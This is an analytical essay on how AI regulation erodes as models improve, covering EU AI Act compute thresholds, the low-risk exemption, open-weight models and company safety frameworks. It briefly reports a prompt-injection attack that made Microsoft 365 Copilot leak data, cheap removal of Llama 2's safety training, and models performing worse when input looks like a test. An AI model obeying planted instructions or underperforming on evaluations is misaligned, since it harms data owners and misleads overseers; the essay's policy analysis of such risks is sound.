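### More computation at the time of use

A user can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer. It can reason through more steps, or try a task many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

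1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 2% of the time looks almost useless in a single try, but in 100 independent tries it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The extra tries only help if the user can recognise a success, which is easy for a program that either breaks into a test server or doesn't, and much harder for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to check.

Computation at the time of use does not count toward a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the AI Act, the revoked American order and the British government's plans do not address it. The California and New York thresholds also count only training. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the trade-off between training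 and use surely differs between tasks.

Barnett points out that if a dangerous result takes a very large amount of computation at the time of use, perhaps only the big data centres can supply it, and governments can watch those. The problem is greater when a moderate amount is enough, because a leading model that may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train can run on a few.

### The same line catches ordinary models

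The computation needed for a given ability is falling, while the largest training runs keep growing. Erben and colleagues estimate that these runs grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2018 and 2024. A fixed threshold that once covered only the most advanced models therefore covers more and more ordinary ones.

When EU negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, only a handful of models had reached its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI has since identified 33. Its list ends around mid-2025 and covers only publicly known models, so the total is certainly higher now. The list includes several video generators and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco that used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 46 times the threshold.

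Companies often keep these figures secret, so Epoch AI has to estimate many of them from benchmark scores. In a test on models with known figures, such estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the 33 models are within about 20% of the threshold, and Epoch AI lists another 22 that it thinks are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. The exact count depends heavily on these estimates, but it is almost certainly growing.

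The American threshold will have the same problem a few years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from past trends to forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for early 2027 range from about 10 to 80 models.

For the EU's threshold to keep covering only the most advanced models, legislators would have to raise it about as fast as the largest training runs grow. At 4.6 times a year, the rate in Epoch AI's forecast, it would rise from 10^25 to almost 10^27 after three years. To keep covering every model with a particular dangerous ability, they would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 over the same period, even if *g* were only 3. These two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,600.

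The wording of the AI Act favours raising the compute threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model does not become harmless when a competitor trains a bigger one. Erben and colleagues' partial answer is that society adapts. A model that finds common software flaws is less useful to criminals once companies have used similar models to fix those flaws. This argument seems weaker when applied to biological weapons, where a model can help an attacker plan faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine.

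### When desktop computers became supercomputers

The United States has faced this problem before. During the Cold War it restricted exports of fast computers because other countries could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. It defined a supercomputer by a fixed speed, which it raised from 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1991 to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

From 1996 the limits depended on the country and the buyer. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the government required a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS. It raised this threshold to 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later, a 27-fold increase in six years.

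Even so, the rules changed more slowly than the computers on sale. In 1997 Congress required companies to notify the government before exporting anything above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, and it required the president to report to Congress and then wait 180 days before raising that threshold. Two years later Apple was advertising its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and students, by saying that the US government had classified it as a weapon. In 2006 officials replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed, partly because MTOPS was a poor measure of modern computers' performance.

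A 1995 study for the US government by Seymour Goodman and colleagues explained when such a limit can work. It has to be higher than the speed foreign buyers can get anyway, because a lower limit only hurts exporters. It also has to be lower than the speed that important military uses require. If ordinary computers become fast enough for those uses, no limit meets both conditions.

Compute thresholds for AI are harder to keep useful than export limits on computers were. The speed needed to simulate a weapon stayed roughly the same while computers improved, so only one of Goodman's two boundaries moved much. With AI, the computation that an unsupervised group can afford is rising while the computation that a dangerous model requires is falling. The comparison is imperfect, since the export rules covered machines and AI thresholds cover what developers do with them. But it shows that raising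 a limit repeatedly, even by large steps, helps only while there is still a gap between the two boundaries.

### How the EU can change its number

The EU legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. The Act's preamble calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*). Article 51(3) therefore requires the Commission to amend it through delegated acts "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Delegated acts are a fast procedure that doesn't reopen the whole law, though Parliament and the member states have three months to object to each one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act contains no formula for the new number and no date by which the Commission must review the current one.

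Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can examine only so many. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26, though some of the eight without one may be as well. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered too few models in mid-2025, and if the forecast is right, it would cover too many by early 2027. Because any particular number goes out of date so quickly, the case for regular reviews is stronger than the case for 10^26.

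Another proposal is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its computation. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold in 2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations. It would update automatically and keep the number of regulated models manageable. However, this works only if the aim is to regulate the leading models, because each new record would raise the threshold and exempt older models that fell below it, including any that were dangerous.

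Governments have mostly asked for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local firms. Two models from the French company Mistral are on Epoch AI's list, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. Bertuzzi reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for companies to contest the classification. The think tank CERRE (2025) objected more fundamentally that one-dimensional thresholds depart from the technologically neutral approach on which the Act was originally built.

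The Commission has been slow to revise the threshold. It planned to brief the member states in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still sets the threshold at 10^25, even though the Digital Omnibus on AI had by then amended other parts of the Act. The Commission seems not to have set a new number by early December.

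The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, began enforcement anyway, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. Shortly before the requests went out, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's incomplete list, so if the threshold covers too many models, the most dangerous ones could get less attention.

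Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This could catch a distilled model or one that further training has made much stronger. *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a current list of all systemic-risk models. Neither the Commission's text of Article 51 nor its FAQ lists any model designated below the threshold.

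### Is a rough first filter good enough?

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who in 2024 led a research laboratory at the language model developer Cohere. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argued that the link between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to base a rule on. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller, newer models outperform, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. By the formula above, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training the small Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. Hooker also stressed that a count of training operations leaves out improvements users can make after training, and that governments had given little justification for the thresholds they picked.

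Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had published the main defence two months earlier, and it already addressed much of what she says. They accept that training computation is a crude measure of risk. They argue that it should serve only as an initial filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely, and that the safeguards a model needs should then depend on tests of what it can do. Heim later co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which takes a similar position.

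The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hooker's examples show that computation can't reliably rank models, especially models from different years, and Heim and Koessler don't claim that it can. A filter only has to be right most of the time about which new models might be able to do something unprecedented. The largest training runs are still a sensible place to look for such models, and no other measure is available before training begins.

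But the laws go further than the defence says regulators should. In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has extra duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. A false alarm can therefore be corrected with some paperwork. In California and New York, the developer's duties depend only on the amount of computation and its revenue.

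A filter's misses are harder to correct because nobody has to look more closely at a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler's argument is strong for the first model with a dangerous ability, which will probably be large, but much weaker for the cheaper models that reproduce the ability a year or two later, some of which anyone may be able to download. The EU can use designation to deal with these later models if somebody notices them in time.

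The American state laws give regulators no comparable power to designate a single model below 10^26 FLOP. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must consider each year whether the definitions in California's law need updating. It can only make recommendations, so the threshold will stay the same until the legislature changes it.

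## How systems classed as low-risk can become dangerous without being reclassified

The EU AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on training computation. Its requirements for AI systems, the finished products built on such models, depend mainly on the purpose intended by the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the product. A simple formula that ranks job applicants can face strict requirements, while a recipe chatbot has very few, even if it runs on the most capable model available. Unlike a computation threshold, a purpose doesn't go out of date as algorithms improve. But the Act also exempts systems whose task seems too small to do much harm, and this exemption depends on a separate assumption about what is technically infeasible.

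### The list of uses and the exemption for small tasks

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it.

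Some systems in these areas do only clerical work. Paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system if its provider intends it to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for a later assessment. A system is never exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate their health, finances, reliability or similar characteristics.

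Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify as low-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list what a provider should document before the product goes on sale: its purpose, the listed use it falls under, the condition it meets and why it doesn't profile anyone. Nobody has to approve this document, but national authorities can ask for it, overrule the provider and fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

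Under the draft, a provider that meets one of the four conditions doesn't have to assess separately whether its system is dangerous. The draft uses a small task as a proxy for small harm, much as HIPAA uses the deletion of listed fields as a proxy for anonymity. It assumes, without saying so, that a system given a small task can have only a small effect.

An older program trained to sort letters into six categories could only output a number from one to six. Companies can now build the same tool on a general-purpose language model, which could also summarise a letter, judge its author or write a reply. Only the model's instructions and the software around it restrict it to sorting, and both are easy to change.

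Outsiders can sometimes change the instructions too. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described how an e-mail with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. The assistant could reveal employees' documents because it needed access to them for its harmless-sounding task of helping employees find and use them.

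### A sorting tool that gradually does more

Suppose a company sells a tool to a city's housing benefit office in January 2028. The tool reads the documents applicants send in and files each one under identity papers, payslips, rental contracts or medical letters. Deciding who gets essential public benefits is on the Annex III list, but filing the paperwork is a narrow procedural task. The Commission's draft gives a very similar example, a system that sorts visa documents into fixed folders. That system can be exempt as long as it doesn't hide documents, label them as more or less useful, or suggest what to do next.

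In 2029 the company replaces the tool's language model with a newer one that reads handwriting better. The tool still only picks a folder. No provision of the Act clearly requires the company to reconsider the exemption after this change. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that was not planned in the initial conformity assessment, the formal check that high-risk systems must pass, and an exempt tool never had one. The European Commission likewise says the rule for third parties applies to those who substantially modify a system that is already high-risk. In this case the gap does little harm, since the worst the tool can do is misfile a letter.

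A year later the company replaces the model again. The new one adds a short note to each document, and some notes are opinions, such as "payslip seems too low for this rent". Nobody at the company asked for this, but clerks start reading the notes before they open the files.

It is unclear whether the tool is still exempt. The four conditions depend on what the provider *intends* the system to do, and the company still intends it to sort. The profiling rule is stricter, because under Article 6 an Annex III system is always high-risk if it "performs" profiling. A note that questions an applicant's finances probably counts as profiling. Under the draft guidelines, however, providers should ask whether the system is "intended to be used" to evaluate people, which makes intention relevant to a rule that legislators based on what a system does. If the final guidelines keep this wording, a company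 could argue that accidental profiling doesn't count.

In 2031 the tool gets web access so that it can recognise unfamiliar documents, such as payslips from foreign employers. The same access lets it look up the applicant and compare their social media posts with their stated income, which is profiling, while looking up a payslip format is not. Whether the tool profiles applicants therefore depends on what the model searches for. The profiling rule can be enforced against such a search once someone discovers it, but giving the tool web access doesn't trigger a new assessment.

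Finally, the tool gains the ability to write to applicants whose documents are missing and close their applications if they don't reply within 30 days. Returning incomplete forms can still be a narrow procedural task under the draft, but closing an application can cost someone their housing benefit. The tool now has a high-risk purpose and loses its exemption. If the company added this function, it has to meet all the high-risk requirements. If the city added it by connecting the tool to its own e-mail and case system, Article 25 makes the city the provider, with the same duties.

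The draft is also fairly strict about agents. Providers have to assess linked components together, so they can't split a benefits decision into ten harmless-looking steps and claim an exemption for each. This rule is probably the draft's best protection against this kind of gradual expansion. But the draft is not binding. The consultation ended on 23 July 2026, and the Commission seems not to have adopted a final version by early December.

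A less dramatic change is harder to catch. Suppose the company lets the tool send reminders but never intends it to close applications. The tool needs access to the case system to record the reminders, so the city's IT department gives it a standard staff account, which can also close or delete files. The documented task is still procedural. But if an applicant hides instructions in an uploaded document, or the model misinterprets its own instructions, the tool could now affect other people's benefits. The provider's assessment must describe the system's purpose but need not list what its account permissions allow.

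The Commission cannot use its power to amend Annex III to reclassify an individual tool. It reviews the list once a year and can add new uses, but housing benefit is already covered. It can also tighten the exemption, and must delete one of the four conditions if solid evidence shows that people would otherwise be less well protected. Deleting a condition would affect every system that relies on it, including thousands of harmless ones. New uses must fall within one of the eight areas. If a class of systems outside those areas became dangerous, such as personal assistants that manage people's shopping and travel, the Commission could not add them this way, and legislators would have to change the Act.

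What a general-purpose system can do plays some part in how the Act treats it. If a company markets an assistant for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission's draft treats those uses as intended, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable given the system's abilities. This doesn't apply to the sorting tool, because its provider describes it narrowly. Two products can therefore run on the same model with the same permissions, and only the one marketed more broadly is classed as high-risk.

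### What the 2026 amendment changed

None of the Annex III rules apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise those companies.

The delay also increases the number of older systems to which the rules may never apply. A high-risk system that is on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A recruitment tool sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. It is not clear whether replacing a system's language model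 counts as a significant design change, although it would be odd if it did not when the model performs most of the system's functions.

What happened to the public register mattered more for silent erosion. The original Act required providers to enter their exempt systems in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this duty, which would have left outsiders with no list of the systems that companies had exempted. The European Parliament and Council rejected the proposal, and in the preamble to the amendment they call registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

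The original form, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex II*, had fields for a short summary of why the system was not high-risk and for the member states where it was available. The amendment shortened the entries by deleting both fields. An entry still names the provider and the product, describes its purpose, gives the condition that the provider relies on and shows whether the system is still on the market.

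A journalist or tenants' group could use the register to find the benefits tool and ask the city about it. But the summary of reasons was the field most likely to reveal an outdated exemption. If the company had written in 2028 that its tool "can only assign documents to folders", a reader in 2031 could have seen that this was no longer true. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but they first need a reason to single out this tool, and without the list of countries they can't easily tell which tools are used in their territory.

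Providers must keep their entries up to date, but the form has no field for the underlying model or the tools it can use. After changing models twice and adding web access, the company could truthfully leave its entry unchanged. The register also has a non-public section for law enforcement, migration and border control, so the public could not look up the visa-sorting system in the Commission's example.

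### Models that nobody can recall

The benefits tool's provider can switch off its web access or go back to an older model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies others have downloaded. Yet the Act gives developers of open-weight models lighter duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model counts as a systemic risk, usually because its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

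There are good reasons for this exemption, since researchers can examine a published model directly and many developers of open models are universities or small firms. But it works best for models whose abilities change little after release. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor their models after release or report serious incidents. This applies to closed models too, but their developers can at least fix a problem once they hear of it.

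Models often become more useful after release without anyone training a new one. In 2024, researchers at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on real bug reports from software projects. When it received files that seemed relevant and had to answer in one go, it fixed 1.3% of the bugs. They then built SWE-agent, a program that let the same model search the project, edit files and run tests, and the model fixed 12.5%. Someone who tested the model only the first way would have judged it nearly useless for this work.

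Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements of this kind in 2023, including better prompts, access to tools and further training. They measured each gain by how much more training computation would have had the same effect. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase and some to more than a twentyfold increase, and the further training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These are rough estimates that depend heavily on the task, and combining two improvements may add less than the sum of their separate gains. Even so, they mean that people who decide whether to release a model based on its abilities at launch can underestimate what the same file will be able to do two years later.

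Further training can also remove safeguards. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A developer that tests only whether its open model refuses dangerous requests therefore learns little about what others can do with it.

OpenAI tried to allow for this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and gave it tools such as web browsing. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model questions. But the test measured only what OpenAI could achieve with the training methods and tools of mid-2025. Anyone who kept a copy can try again with those of 2027, and if they succeed,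 OpenAI can warn people but can't withdraw the model.

Open models are also not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed by about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average gap since 2023 at about three months. The two studies measured the gap differently, so it may not have shrunk this much, and open models may do better on benchmarks than in practice. But if three months is even roughly right, an ability that first appears in a closed model can appear in a freely downloadable one before the Commission's next annual review of Annex III.

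The 2026 amendment does include one rule that depends directly on what a system can do. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this and, unless they have adequate safeguards, systems whose "capabilities" make it a foreseeable and repeatable result. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban just by describing its image generator as a tool for artists. If users get around the safeguards, the provider has to take reasonable corrective measures, and the preamble takes into account how the system was released, including whether it was open source. This is sensible, because a developer can't repair copies it can't reach, but it also weakens the duty to correct problems in openly released systems, which are the hardest to fix.

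A safety check is easier to repair if someone still controls it. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the genetic sequences of listed pathogens and toxins, assuming that anything dangerous will resemble something on the list. AI protein-design tools weakened that assumption, and screening providers then updated their software to catch more of the new designs.

### The case for classifying by use

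Defenders of the Act's approach have a strong argument that harm depends more on use than on ability. Australia's Robodebt scheme needed only arithmetic. From 2015, the government spread people's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported every two weeks. This made people with irregular work appear to have been overpaid benefits, and the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 of them. A rule based on the software's abilities would have classed it as harmless. Under a rule like Annex III, a system with this purpose would be high-risk, provided it was advanced enough to count as AI.

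Classifying systems by ability would also cover far too much. The same language model might run a benefits tool, a recipe chatbot and a program that drafts birthday cards. If the model's abilities decided the class, all three would need risk management and technical records, although two of them pose little risk of harm. In its draft, the Commission defends the fixed list of uses on the ground that it leaves out most AI systems, even within the eight areas.

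Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed this problem. If the high-risk requirements are excessive, the exemption becomes more valuable because it spares routine software from them. Excessive requirements also give companies a stronger reason to describe their products as narrowly as possible and to avoid reconsidering the description.

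This defence is weaker for agents, because their use isn't settled when they go on sale. Meyers and colleagues, whose think tank project received support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, argue that agents fit neither of the Act's main categories well, and that much of their risk depends on how customers deploy them. They suggest relying less on roles fixed in advance and more on sharing information about problems after release.

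Robodebt also shows that the software was dangerous because the government had given it authority to claim money. In the benefits office, replacing a model that can only choose a folder probably doesn't justify the cost of a new assessment. Giving the tool a staff account does justify that cost, even if its official task stays the same, but the Act doesn't clearly require a new assessment in that case.

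## Why capability thresholds become hard to apply as models improve

The companies that build the most capable models also have their own safety rules, which depend mainly on what a model can do. A model that could help someone build a weapon would face stricter rules regardless of how much computation its training took or what purpose its developer declared. But the company first has to find out whether the model has such an ability, and this gets harder as models improve.

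### The if-then design

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks usually consist of if-then promises. The company describes a dangerous ability that its models don't have yet, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. The description is called a *capability threshold*.

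Tying safeguards to capability thresholds lets people agree on what to do if dangerous models arrive, even if they disagree about how soon that will happen. It also costs little while models are weak, because the expensive safeguards are only required once a model reaches the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices (people with basic relevant training) make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model is Critical if, for example, it would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing the model.

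Both companies left some of the safeguards for higher thresholds unspecified. Anthropic described its first two sets of safeguards in detail and left the later ones largely undefined. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. It was reasonable not to invent protections for models that nobody had seen, but a company whose model crossed one of the upper thresholds would have to stop or write new rules in a hurry.

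### How a company clears a model

If a model is below the threshold, the company can release it without the extra safeguards. It justifies the release as safe with an *inability argument*, which is that tests show the model can't do the harmful thing. Until April 2025 OpenAI relied on such arguments in all the areas it tracked. It wrote then that its models' "own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

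The table lists the steps of the argument, based mostly on OpenAI's procedure, and what must be true for each step to work.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Experts describe how someone could cause the harm and what help they would need from a model. | They have not missed an easier way. |
| The company picks tests that stand in for that help. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. | Any model that could give the help would pass the tests. |
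| Testers try to get the best performance out of the model, using its highest settings and a version that rarely refuses. | Attackers could not get much more out of it. |
| The company compares the scores with levels it set in advance. | The levels are low enough to catch a dangerous model. |
| The company releases the model without the extra safeguards. | The result stays true for as long as people use the model. |

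At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If scores on the automated tests stay below set levels, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. Slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials with people, are optional.

### When models pass every test

An inability argument depends on a model failing a test that every dangerous model would pass, which shows that the model isn't dangerous in that way. A pass proves much less, since a model can pass a virology exam without being able to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

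Suppose that before testing, a company thinks there is a probability *a* that its new model can give a novice serious help. A model with this ability passes the tests with probability *s*, and a model without it passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the probability that the model has the ability is

a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × q).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance a model is dangerous (*a*) is 10%, that a dangerous model passes the test 99% of the time (*s*), and that a harmless one passes 30% of the time (*q*). If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.2%, which makes a strong inability argument. If it passes, the chance rises to 27%. A few years later, models have learned so much textbook biology that even harmless ones pass 90% of the time. The company then learns almost nothing from a pass, which raises the estimate only from 10% to 11%.

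When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model was above its threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It switched on the stricter safeguards anyway, including better protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers.

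When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is low. It added that the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more capable models are available before the trials end.

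Developers have also had trouble ruling out other abilities. Anthropic's policy required a special safety argument for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). A few months later OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

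Anthropic could respond well in 2025 because it had changed its policy in October 2024 to require evidence that a model was far enough below a threshold. When it could no longer show this, the model got the stricter safeguards. A framework that required proof that the model was above the threshold would have allowed its release without those safeguards, given the same test results. The safeguards include classifiers that sometimes block legitimate biologists, but Anthropic says they were manageable.

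### When the comparison point moves

Frameworks often define a dangerous ability by *uplift*, which is how much a model helps someone compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Measured uplift therefore depends on which tools the company uses for comparison. If it always uses the tools available on the day of the test, those tools include the previous model.

Suppose a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous project. Each new model from a company multiplies that chance by 1.5, and the company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles it.

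| Tools | Chance of success | Uplift over the previous tools | Uplift over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools | 1.0% | – | – |
| Model A | 1.5% | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Model B | 2.3% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Model C | 3.4% | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Model D | 5.1% | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| Model E | 7.6% | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |

Model B triggers the safeguards when measured against 2021, but no model ever triggers them when measured against the previous model, even though 76 out of 1,000 novices would now succeed instead of 10. In general, if each model multiplies the chance of success by *r*, the *n*th model's uplift over the fixed starting point is *rⁿ*, which eventually passes any threshold, while its uplift over the previous model stays at *r*.

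A trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who had Opus 4 scored 63%. Opus 4's uplift was therefore about 2.5 times when compared with the internet alone, but only 1.5 times when compared with Sonnet 4, which came out the same day. The groups were small, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

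OpenAI's 2025 framework prevents this drift by naming a year. For biology, it measures the help a novice gets against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", before chatbots were in wide use. For AI research, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One way a model can be Critical is by producing an improvement as large as the one between two recent OpenAI models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

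A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It isn't clear whether "existing" means in 2025 or on the day of the test, and what counts as reasonably well defended will change as defenders adopt AI too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets a baseline date, in a footnote. Its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. In the footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, in a world where the best available AI models are those of 2023.

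A fixed date makes the experiment harder to run, because in 2026 it's difficult to find volunteers who have never learned anything from a chatbot, or to give them a search engine without AI answers. A fixed date also doesn't solve the problem of tests that every model passes.

Using today's tools as the baseline instead is reasonable, because someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the release would change. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, restricting the model may achieve little. But if five companies have equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own adds nothing to the other four, and by this reasoning none of them needs to restrict its model.

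OpenAI uses the 2021 comparison to decide whether a model is High, and considers other developers' releases separately. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. It must also announce the change publicly, so people would at least know that a dangerous model was on sale with weaker protection.

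### When testers miss part of the ability

Tests measure what testers manage to get out of a model. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought the effect on its results was probably small.

OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may be able to do. Under the framework, testers should use the best available scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and let it work through a task. But attackers will later have better ones, and a better scaffold can turn a nearly useless model into a fairly capable one, as with the bug-fixing model in the previous section. Tests can also understate an ability if a model performs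 worse when its input looks like a test.

Anthropic's first policy included a buffer to allow for later improvements. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold in effective computation, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a single improvement after training could often use up nearly all of this buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates because it could not reliably predict how large the buffer needed to be.

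Silent erosion depends more on what happens to models already on the market. OpenAI's framework applies to new or updated deployments and to significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. If people outside the company publish a much better scaffold, the framework doesn't clearly require OpenAI to test an old model again, although it does say that the company watches for new techniques and reassesses its *tests* as needed. Smaller models that OpenAI distils from a model below the High threshold also ordinarily need no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to believe that they have become much more capable. An early mistake about the larger model can therefore carry over to the smaller ones.

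### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic replaced most of its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and gave three main reasons. First, fixed capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, so it had a weak case when it tried to persuade governments and competitors to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for more capable models. For this it cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

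The old policy tied future capability levels to lists of safeguards. The new one still describes dangerous abilities, but pairs each with an argument the developer should be able to make. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, the developer should make a "strong argument" that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

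Anthropic recommends these strong arguments for the whole industry but says it can't promise to follow that recommendation alone. Its more modest firm commitments are to keep its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and how well it is controlling them.

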